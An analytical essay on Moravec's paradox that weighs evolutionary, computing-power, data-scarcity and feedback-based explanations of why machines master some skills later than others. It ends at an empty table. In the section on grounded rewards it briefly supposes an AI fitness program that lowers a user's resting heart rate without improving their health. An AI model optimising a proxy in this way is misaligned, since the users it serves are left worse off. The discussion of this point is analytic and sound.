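# Moravec's paradox and the data-scarcity explanation of which skills machines master last

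## Moravec's original claim and the argument behind it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard, such as playing chess or proving theorems, were fairly easy to program into computers, while perception and movement, which people find easy, were very hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was fairly easy to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but difficult or impossible to make them perceive and move about as well as a one-year-old child. AI researchers still repeat the remark, often to predict what machines will be able to do next. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it.

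Moravec's paradox concerns the order in which machines acquire skills, which people have explained in different ways. Moravec's evolutionary explanation is that the longer and more strongly natural selection has refined a skill, the harder it is to reproduce in a machine. Later writers look instead at how machines learn. The data-scarcity explanation is that machines lag at skills with few recorded examples to learn from. The feedback explanation is that they lag at skills where nobody can grade an attempt quickly, cheaply and accurately.

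These later accounts rely on a few terms. Pretraining means training a model to predict large amounts of existing text, images or other data. Reinforcement learning means training a model on its own attempts by rewarding the ones that score well. A verifiable reward is a training score based on an objective check, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Research judgment, or research taste, is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, design informative experiments and decide what the results mean. This skill is recent in evolutionary terms and leaves few records, so the evolutionary and data-scarcity explanations can lead to different predictions about when machines will master it.

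Moravec had two arguments, one about computing power and one about evolution. The evolutionary argument is the famous one, but he made the argument about computing power earlier and spent more pages on it.

### The argument from computing power

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, written while he was a graduate student at Stanford, Moravec (1976) blamed AI's disappointing results on slow machines. His main calculation was for vision. He treated an image as a million points because the optic nerve has about a million fibres. He assumed that the visual cortex was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as picking out edges, and that the eye handled ten images a second. That makes 10,000 simple operations on million-point images every second. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories at the time, needed at least 10 seconds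 for one such operation on a picture a sixteenth of that size, and so 160 seconds for a full one. It was therefore too slow by a factor of 1.6 million (10,000 times 160). Moravec cut this figure roughly tenfold because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He also calculated the number of states that 40 billion neurons could reach if each switched up to a thousand times a second, and again found the brain about a million times ahead.

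Moravec expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper in five years and ten times cheaper again in the next five, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain. He compared the situation to early aviation, where designers struggled because they lacked a light engine, and wrote that with enough power "a shingle will fly".

The better-known version of the estimate is in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina well, and robot vision programs do a similar job, so it offers a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computing. The human retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a motion at one spot, and refreshes them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about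 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal. In MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, the sum is:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Each step of the estimate is simple, but the result is uncertain. In 1976 Moravec put the requirement at a million PDP-10s, each worth a little under 1 MIPS. *The Universal Robot* (1991) put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, and by 1998 he had raised that to 100 million, about a hundred times his 1976 figure. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised structure, could represent the rest of the brain. He proposed counting neurons instead of volume, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times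 as large as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total was therefore too small, but his ratio actually gives a lower total, 1 to 10 million MIPS. His other estimate, based on the traffic between columns of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, since evolution could as easily build two small neurons as one large one, but he admitted that the retina might be more or less densely packed with computation than average brain tissue. Because the estimate can change by a factor of a thousand or more depending on what is counted, it is useful for little more than showing that the computers of 1976 were far too small.

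Moravec thought chess confirmed his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and he got the fraction by dividing Deep Blue's figure by his estimate for the brain. The calculation also fits poorly with the idea that reasoning takes little computation, since by Moravec's measure beating the best human player took as much computing power as 3,000 retinas.

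Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributes AI's poor progress between 1960 and 1990 to a lack of computing power. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful over that period, but he found that the typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect. His explanation is that budgets shrank as computers got cheaper, so researchers moved from ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s to million-dollar ones in the 1970s, then to minicomputers at $100,000 and workstations at $10,000. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read print, recognise speech and drive across country. On this account, the thirty years of slow progress are almost no evidence of how difficult AI is. Moravec also estimated the power needed for different visual tasks. A program could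 follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS, while finding objects in clutter would take about 10,000 MIPS.

Limited computing power can explain the paradox without evolution. A 1-MIPS machine can run a checkers program but not a vision program, so checkers looks easy and vision looks hopeless.

John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), notes dated seventeen days after the essay. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. But he thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems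 were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". McCarthy also used Moravec's own figures to argue that more than speed was missing. By those figures, a PDP-10 would take about 160,000 seconds, or under two days, to do everything the visual system does to a single picture, and a newer model would take about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, yet he had no program that saw correctly but slowly.

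Moravec's texts contain an answer to this. Researchers find good methods by trying many bad ones, and they cannot try many when each picture takes two days. In 1998 he remarked that programs for finding objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and that research careers were too short for anything much more elaborate. That is a fair reply, but it changes the role of computing power in the argument, because fast machines then speed up the search for a method rather than replace it. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in power. Much later, in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec allowed that a sufficiently abstract program might achieve humanlike intelligence on existing computers, but added that devising it might be superhumanly difficult. By then the two positions were quite close. Later events give Moravec some support. Narayanan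 notes that the main ideas of deep learning dated from the 1980s, but the advance in computer vision around 2012 had to wait for graphics processors.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the same 1998 commentary. He noted that many AI researchers had avoided the fields in Moravec's examples, including chess, image analysis and speech, because progress there seemed to depend on computer speed. Those researchers had chosen problems where the limit seemed to be how much knowledge a program had, and Hanson questioned why progress on these problems should follow computer speed. Moravec replied that intuition needed "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed. When Hanson pressed him on how machines would acquire that knowledge, Moravec said that computing power set the pace under current circumstances, and that larger systems would need far more experimentation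 and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's logic, it would be best to dismiss most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that cutting a thousand researchers to ten would bring adequate hardware forward from year 20 to year 14, but ten people could not carry out enough trial and error to use it. Even Moravec, the chief advocate of computing power, therefore treated it as one input among several. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser described in his 1998 paper, illustrates this. Raj Reddy's group demonstrated it in 1992 on about 115 MIPS of hardware, and it also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

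### The argument from evolution

Computing power alone doesn't explain why seeing a block should take so many more operations than planning where to put it. *The Universal Robot* describes the surprise of the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed outright, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. The gap remained in 1991. By then Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot to find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

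Moravec argued that the ancestors of human beings survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving, and that large parts of their brains became efficient at both. Nobody admires these skills, because every person and most animals have them. Abstract thought, by his account, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The parts of the brain that do it are not well organised for it, and people are not very good at it "in an absolute sense". They could not notice this until computers began to compete with them. In *Mind Children* he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and abstract thought "a new trick", which is hard for people but not especially hard in itself.

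The words "in an absolute sense" are important to the claim, because Moravec assumed that one scale of difficulty could measure both proving a theorem and taking a step. He put numbers on that scale in 1991, writing that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. His example was William Shanks, who spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating pi to 707 digits but made an error after the 527th, whereas a computer in 1989 produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec judged people and computers about equal in very narrow areas of rational thought, such as chess and theorem proving, and computers a million times less capable than people in perception and the control of movement.

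Moravec also placed common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving in that last group, which summaries of the paradox tend to leave out. He observed that a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The reasoning he considered easy used small amounts of clean information that people had prepared beforehand, and he never claimed that judgment in the open world would be easy.

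The evolutionary argument has a gap. Long refinement implies that humans see and walk to a high standard, but not that this standard is hard to reach by another route. Moravec's favourite comparison in 1976 was flight, which birds, bats and insects had all evolved under strong selection. Yet, as he wrote himself, engineers far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of their first successes. A defender can reply that aeroplanes did so in speed and load, but not in skills such as landing on a twig. McCarthy made the more general point in his notes that animal minds had to evolve, and that evolution cannot reach some possible designs. He added that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms, so a skill's age is a poor measure of how much it has been refined.

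In 1976, Moravec drew an encouraging lesson from biology. His essay from that year discusses octopuses, crows and dolphins at length, and describes an octopus that worked out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Octopuses and vertebrates developed large brains and imaging eyes independently, and he argued that if blind variation could do this more than once, intelligence need not be so difficult to build. This is compatible with his later view that skills with a long evolutionary history are hard to engineer, since a long series of small improvements can be both feasible and laborious. But evolutionary history alone does not settle which lesson should guide an engineer, and later defenders have added conditions. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* treats great age as only one of two properties that mark the tasks the brain performs with highly optimised methods.

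Other writers made similar observations for different reasons. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". On his account, a skill that people perform unconsciously is hard to describe and therefore hard to program, however old the skill is. This would apply to a doctor's practised eye as well as a toddler's balance. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, spent the 1980s building machines that sensed and acted without reasoning. He later recalled that early AI had identified intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", which means the paradox partly reflects what those scientists found difficult. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of the field's first 35 years was that "the hard problems are easy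 and the easy problems are hard".

### The landscape of human competence

Moravec's 1998 paper illustrates the evolutionary argument with a "landscape of human competence". The lowlands are skills such as arithmetic and rote memorization, the foothills are theorem proving and chess playing, and the high peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Advancing computers are a flood that slowly rises over the landscape. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had now reached the foothills. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

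The map doesn't include research judgment or any kind of science. The nearest label is theorem proving, which is in the foothills. But Moravec did not expect machines to do research early. The timetable in *The Universal Robot* has robots first moving around, then learning from experience, then simulating their surroundings, and only in the 2030s reasoning about the world as people do. Machines "doing the research" and running the companies come after 2050.

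The physicist Max Tegmark redrew Moravec's landscape in his book *Life 3.0* (2017); Alan D. Thompson reprints the drawing's caption and some of the text around it in *AI: The Great Flood* (2023). Tegmark added a critical sea level, at which machines can do AI design and so can raise the water themselves. He also changed what height means. In Moravec's version, the high ground is where humans are strong, which is in the skills that long mattered for survival. His map therefore predicts that machines will reach those skills last, and that prediction could be wrong. Tegmark instead defines height as difficulty for computers. The water then covers the highest ground last by definition, so no result could count against that claim.

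### Newell's myth and Narayanan's missing tasks

Newell (1983), one of the founders of AI, described the idea and dismissed it five years before *Mind Children*. His *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* recounts the field's history as a series of disputes, and he warns that he is a partisan in some of them. By his account, researchers split into two camps in the late 1950s. Those who thought in terms of continuous signals and networks worked on recognizing patterns in printed characters, speech and images. Those who thought in terms of programs and symbols worked on games, theorems and puzzles, and kept the name of AI. The second camp considered the first camp's tasks intellectually trivial. "But just because of that," Newell writes, "a myth grew up" that it was relatively easy to automate the higher reasoning functions and very difficult to automate those that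 people share with other animals. Work on recognition then seemed fundamental to intelligence, and work on problem solving seemed an add-on.

Newell explains where the belief came from, but a belief with a discreditable origin can still be true. His chapter does contain evidence about whether it is true, although he does not present it for that purpose. Theorem-proving programs flourished in the late 1960s but hit their limits within a few years. They could handle only trivial tasks, and real mathematics looked as far off as ever. Reasoning, then, was also hard for machines once the problems grew. Recognition, meanwhile, turned out to involve reasoning. A 1965 program by Lawrence Roberts identified solid shapes in a scene by dividing it into parts and drawing inferences from a model of what could be there. If seeing takes inference, the easy and hard halves of the mind are less distinct than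 the paradox requires. Moravec himself wrote in 1998 that Newell, McCarthy and their followers had made a giant mistake in hoping to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought".

Narayanan's more damaging objection is about sampling. To test the paradox, he says, one would measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines and plot the two against each other, which nobody has done. People who find the paradox convincing are thinking of the tasks that AI researchers find interesting, and those come from only two corners of the plot. One contains tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, which make good research challenges, and the other contains tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, which make good products. Tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness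 of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, get little attention, although programmers handle thousands of them. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

Suppose there are 400 tasks, split evenly by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. Suppose also that researchers discuss 90 of every 100 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10 of every 100 that are easy for both or hard for both. The table shows the total number of tasks in each group, with the number discussed in brackets.

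| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 (10) | 100 (90) |
| Hard for people | 100 (90) | 100 (10) |

Over all 400 tasks the correlation is zero. Among the 200 that researchers discuss, nine in ten of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and the correlation is (10 × 10 − 90 × 90) / (100 × 100), or −0.8. Selection can even reverse the sign. Suppose there are 300 tasks in each dull corner (easy for both people and machines, or hard for both) and 100 in each interesting one (easy for one and hard for the other). The true correlation is then +0.5, so tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines as well. If researchers discuss one in twenty of the dull tasks and three in five of the interesting ones, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.6.

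Moravec's defenders can best reply that this kind of selection requires knowing how a task turns out before deciding whether to count it, and the researchers who connected cameras and arms to their computers did not know. Many early researchers expected vision to be solved soon after chess and algebra, and Moravec's account of the block-stacking robots opens with "What a shock!" His chess example is even harder to explain by selection, because choosing a move and physically making it are parts of the same activity, and machines were excellent at the first and poor at the second.

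A defender can also say that the evolutionary explanation is about how old and refined a skill is, not how difficult people find it. Old, refined skills should be hard to reproduce, but recent skills need not all be easy, so undeciphered scripts are not counterexamples. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines take more explaining, since judging brightness is surely an ancient ability. Presumably the ancient ability is to judge how bright a surface is under changing light and shadow, which is much harder than averaging pixel values. This is reasonable, but if the defender may redescribe a task after seeing how machines perform on it, very few results could count against the explanation.

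The list of examples used to support the paradox has also been subject to selection since 1988. Narayanan points out that computer vision used to be a standard example, and that nobody cites it any more because machines learned to do it. A rule will always look well supported if its counterexamples are dropped from the list. Moravec's observations about checkers, blocks and chess pieces were true of the machines of his time, and the objection doesn't change that. But it removes the basis for a general law, and so for predicting how hard a new task will be for machines from how hard people find it.

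Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story for other reasons. The reasoning systems that Moravec praised in *Mind Children*, such as the block-arranging planner STRIPS, worked in small closed worlds with complete rules, and programs of that type failed outside them. Moravec had said that reasoning is effective only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If so, Narayanan suggests, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without that knowledge. He guesses that the limits come instead from the feedback and knowledge available to a program, which have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately and without error which ones it won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get equally quick feedback on which are good. A program that reasons about medicine has only the medical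 knowledge that people have collected so far.

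## Explanations from scarce data and weak feedback

Narayanan guessed that feedback and knowledge limit what machines can do, and that human biology has little to do with those limits. Others reached similar conclusions from an older problem. Before machines could learn, a programmer had to write down how to do a task, and people often cannot say how they do things.

### Tacit knowledge and the need for examples

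The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but nobody can describe the face precisely enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. The economist David Autor named the idea Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper and used it to explain which jobs computers had changed. Computers had replaced people in routine office and factory work, where someone could write out the procedure. They had much less effect on manual jobs such as cleaning, which call for visual recognition and adapting to circumstances, or on professional and managerial jobs, which call for intuition, creativity and persuasion.

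Autor groups skills differently from Moravec. Moravec's evolutionary explanation separates cleaners from managers, because seeing and handling things are ancient skills and running a company is not. Autor groups them together under Polanyi's paradox, because neither can write down what they know. The paradox also applies to parts of science, such as thinking of a hypothesis to explain a puzzling result. That skill is recent in evolutionary terms, but scientists cannot state the rules for it, just as they cannot state the rules for recognising a face.

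Machine learning removed the need to state the rules. In supervised learning, the most successful method of the 2010s, a developer collects inputs paired with correct outputs, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "not cat". A program with millions of adjustable numbers predicts a label, compares it with the correct one, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After enough corrections, the numbers amount to a rule for recognizing cats that nobody has ever stated, but people have to supply many thousands of labelled examples.

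This change overturned some forecasts. In an influential 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could specify the problem, with criteria for success that are "quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, counts this as a failed prediction because language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written a procedure. But he adds that clear criteria still matter for another reason, because they make reinforcement learning easier. The forecast's emphasis on clear criteria therefore remains part of the feedback explanation.

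According to the data-scarcity explanation, machines need examples to learn a skill, and examples can be scarce in more than one way. Some skills leave hardly any record, while others leave many records of the finished work but few of how it was done. A finished chair shows little of how the carpenter held the chisel, and a published proof leaves out the failed attempts. To learn how someone made a decision, a machine would need a reasoning record, meaning an account of how they reached it and which options they rejected. The number of documents in a field can therefore greatly overstate how much they teach about the skill of producing them.

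The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell turned these considerations into a checklist. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, gave eight main criteria for a task that suits machine learning, and Carnegie Mellon University, where Mitchell works, counts 21 in the full version. The eight are roughly these:

- The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
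- Large digital sets of input-output pairs exist, or somebody can create them.
- The task gives clear feedback, with definable goals and measures.
- It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the program reached its decision.
- Users can tolerate errors and do not need a provably correct or optimal answer.
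- The thing to learn does not change quickly over time.
- The task needs no specialised dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The second and third criteria summarize the data-scarcity and feedback explanations. The last repeats Moravec's observation about movement without explaining it. The criterion about long chains of reasoning has held up least well. Silver and Sutton (2025) note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the program AlphaProof has since reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which consists almost entirely of such reasoning. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were describing supervised learning, where a program needs examples of each kind of answer. AlphaProof could check its own attempts with a proof checker, so in this case good feedback made up for the difficulty of the reasoning. The checklist treats the criteria as separate items, so it doesn't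 show that one may compensate for another.

### Erdil's account of evolution and data

An explanation of that sort needs an account of how the factors trade off. Erdil (2024) attempts one in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* by combining the evolutionary and data-scarcity explanations, and he describes the result as speculative.

Erdil first compares how much information the brain and the genome hold. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a list of their strengths at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, rather than the 400 megabytes Erdil gives. His argument still holds with the corrected figure, because the list of synapse strengths would be about 130,000 times as large as the genome,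 or about 17,000 times as large at one bit per synapse. Erdil also mentions that a person's genome compresses to 4 megabytes, but this measures how one person's DNA differs from another's, and the DNA that everyone shares also helps to build the brain.

Erdil concludes that evolution cannot have set the brain's connections one by one. It must instead have shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each brain then acquires its connections during life. This holds for connections that the genome would have to list individually, but a short rule can generate a large regular structure, which leaves room for inborn skill. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, after very little practice. For movement, evolution may have supplied something closer to a finished skill than to a good way of learning one.

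Erdil next estimates how much computation a lifetime of learning takes, assuming that each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second and that each firing is worth about one arithmetic operation. The brain then performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so the total is between 10²³ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit for training computation. Erdil noted in 2025 that the largest models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP about two years earlier.

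Erdil then argues by elimination. He takes performance to depend on computing power, data and algorithms. The largest models match or exceed the brain in computing power, and they train on far more data than a person encounters. Since they still do worse than people at some tasks, he concludes that the brain has better algorithms for those tasks. He expects this for skills that natural selection has had time to improve, and where improvement brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Age alone would wrongly predict that computers are bad at basic communication, which is an old skill but one they perform far faster. Erdil argues that communicating well brings little advantage among animals that communicate badly, so selection on the skill was weak.

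A machine with a worse learning algorithm than the brain's can still catch up if it has enough data. Language models have lower sample efficiency than people, meaning they improve less from each example or attempt, but they make up for it by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Machines should therefore lag most at skills where natural selection gave the brain much better algorithms and extra data cannot close the gap. They should do best where they have a large advantage in data and only a small disadvantage in algorithms. Erdil expects machines to master software engineering, music, digital art and the abstract parts of research early, and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons late.

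The elimination step is weak because it assumes that machines have at least as much data as people for the task in question. That is clearly true of text but much less clear for movement, since a child spends years moving its own hands and feeling what happens, and developers have no comparable body of recordings to train on. A shortage of data could therefore fully explain the lag in the skills that the paradox is mainly about, without better algorithms in the brain. Erdil relies partly on the lag itself as evidence for better algorithms. He grants that a longer period of selection helps only if better designs were there to find, and he takes AI's poor performance on some tasks as a reason, though not a decisive one, to think they were. This reasoning is circular, because the claim about algorithms is also meant to explain the lag. Avoiding the circularity would require giving a machine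 and an animal the same amount of experience at old and recent skills and comparing how much each learned.

He also doesn't specify how much data makes up for how much evolution. His account gives firm predictions for a recent skill with abundant data and for an ancient skill with little. For the cases in between, it could fit almost any order unless someone measured that tradeoff first.

### Variation between people as a test

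Nobody can directly observe how strongly selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests comparing the median person with the best people after equal training. If the gap is wide, selection has probably done little to improve the skill, and machines should acquire it sooner, because strong selection spreads a good design through the whole population. He writes that nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one person's genes could easily make them ten times as productive in mathematical research. People judge a skill to be easy when everyone is about equally good at it, which would explain why they thought chess was harder than walking.

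Readers of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this test. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose control of their bodies few people could match however much they trained. Another replied that walking and running are ancient but such sports are not. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine, 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary person given 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best chess players.

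The reply shows why the test is hard to apply. It measures running by time and chess by who wins, so the two gaps have no common unit for comparison. If running were scored by who wins, the ordinary person would lose every race, and the gap would look as wide as in chess. The difficulty of the task also matters. People differ little at picking up a cup, however evolution shaped the skill, because nearly everyone can do it and there is little to gain from doing it better, but they differ enormously at playing the violin, which uses the same hands.

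The record of what machines have learned is mixed too. Mental arithmetic and chess fit the test, since people vary widely at both and computers were good at them early. Reading printed letters does not fit, because literate adults are almost equally good at it. By the test, it should have been hard for machines, but Moravec himself reported that programs were reading print by the 1990s. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so selection cannot have made readers so alike. Years of schooling and a low limit on how good anyone can get explain it better. Writing hit songs is also a problem for the test. People differ greatly at it, so it should be easy for machines, but in Narayanan's view, predicting which songs will succeed is hard for both people and machines.

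Erdil admits that the measure "doesn't always work well" and treats it as one signal among many. Even that gives it too much weight, because no study has held training time fixed across a broad sample of skills and compared the gaps between people with the dates when machines caught up. Without such a study, wide variation between scientists is very weak evidence that machines will soon do their work.

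### Feedback and the chance to practise

AlphaProof could learn from proof attempts that no human had recorded, because a computer could check which ones were correct. According to the feedback explanation, this kind of grading is the main factor in how soon machines master a skill.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. For other tasks the reverse is true. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people, and Wei observes that many scientific hypotheses are like this. His "verifier's law" is that how easily developers can train AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five conditions that make training easier:

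- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as pass or fail them.

One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a given size, meets all five. A program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement and determine which of two is better.

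Wei also explains how people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests beforehand. With an answer key, marking a mathematics problem only requires comparing two numbers, and a good set of tests makes a program similarly easy to check. A task that is hard to check today may therefore become easy once somebody has written the tests. This makes the feedback explanation more useful to engineers than the evolutionary one, since nobody can change how long ago a skill evolved.

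Under Wei's law, robots also progress slowly for a different reason, which is the speed of iteration. Wei attributes AI's faster progress in the digital world to this speed. A program can run and fail thousands of times while a robot picks up one cup, and that would be true even if human hands had evolved recently.

The evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. If so, researchers have mostly measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, and have little data on harder-to-check tasks for comparison. Narayanan found the same sampling problem in Moravec's paradox. The word "proportional" is also figurative, because verifiability has no unit of measurement.

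Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *Verifiability* (2025). He writes that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether somebody could specify the steps, whereas now it is whether a machine can practise the job. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (the machine can start again after each attempt), efficient (it can make a great many attempts) and rewardable (each attempt is scored automatically). Machines have to learn other skills by imitating people or through generalisation, where training on one task happens to improve another, and Karpathy regards both as weaker. He uses this to explain why language models are strong at mathematics and programming but behind in creative and strategic work and in tasks that need common sense.

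Karpathy's later remarks complicate this explanation. In the interview published with *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he says that ability depends on both whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care". His example is chess, at which OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He thinks they improved because the pretraining set included a large amount of chess data, not because of a general gain in intelligence. Chess is about as easy to grade as any task, but by his account the improvement came from examples. The explanation is also harder to test because AI companies put most effort into skills that are both easy to grade and worth money, and either could be the reason for rapid progress in programming.

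A comparison within programming avoids part of this difficulty. Karpathy complains that models write code that usually works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle, and that he could not get a model to simplify a small teaching program of his as far as he wanted. Companies care about code, and the models have read a great deal of good code. But tests can show whether a program runs, while no comparable score exists for elegance, and Karpathy suspects that this is why taste has not improved. This is one programmer's impression, but it is the right kind of evidence, because writing working code and writing elegant code are skills of nearly the same age with nearly the same supply of examples. He sees no fundamental obstacle, and says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, for instance by having several language models judge a piece of writing.

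Others doubt that checking is so easy to arrange. The software researcher Alperen Keles, whose work on verification Wei recommends, observes that two people would not write the same tests for the same system, so a program can pass one person's tests and fail to do what another needed. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* gives the example of an AI-written biography of the programmer Tim Bray, which contained many subtle errors that only Bray would notice. The biography meets Wei's first condition because the facts of Bray's life are objective, but checking it requires asking him.

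### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, go further than Wei and Karpathy, arguing that imitation has a limit however many examples there are. Human records contain only what people already know, so they cannot contain a theorem nobody has proved. AI developers have also used up most of the best records, or soon will. A learner that makes its own attempts can produce as much new data as it needs. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more.

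Their second argument is that if an expert judges a proposed experiment by reading it, the machine learns to satisfy the expert and cannot discover good ideas that the expert would reject. They call this human prejudgement and contrast it with a grounded reward, which comes from what happens after the machine acts. A person can supply a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted, but not by judging the recipe on paper.

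Silver and Sutton expect no shortage of grounded rewards, since so much can be measured, including costs, exam results, crop yields and heart rates. But many of these would be proxies for what people actually want. A fitness program could lower a user's resting heart rate without making them healthier. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the combination of signals according to how satisfied users say they are. Slow feedback is a harder problem. In one of their examples, a scientific agent tries to reduce global warming, with measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. That reward is grounded, but it takes years to respond to the agent's actions, and it is also affected by everything else people do. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did well in simulators with one precise reward but did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world.

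AlphaProof also relied on human data, since it started from human proofs. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without it. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, the company trains agents with no pretraining and no human data. If this worked outside games and simulators, a lack of human records could no longer explain why machines lag at a skill, and of the two explanations only weak feedback would remain.

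### How much a grade can teach

Information theory puts a limit on what a machine can learn from a grade alone. Suppose that a machine passes a fraction *p* of its attempts and receives only a pass or a fail each time. The average information in one grade, measured in bits, is at most:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the formula gives exactly 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.01, a pass gives 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts. The other 99 attempts are failures that the machine could have predicted, and each gives about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

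| Share of attempts that pass | Bits per grade, at most | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
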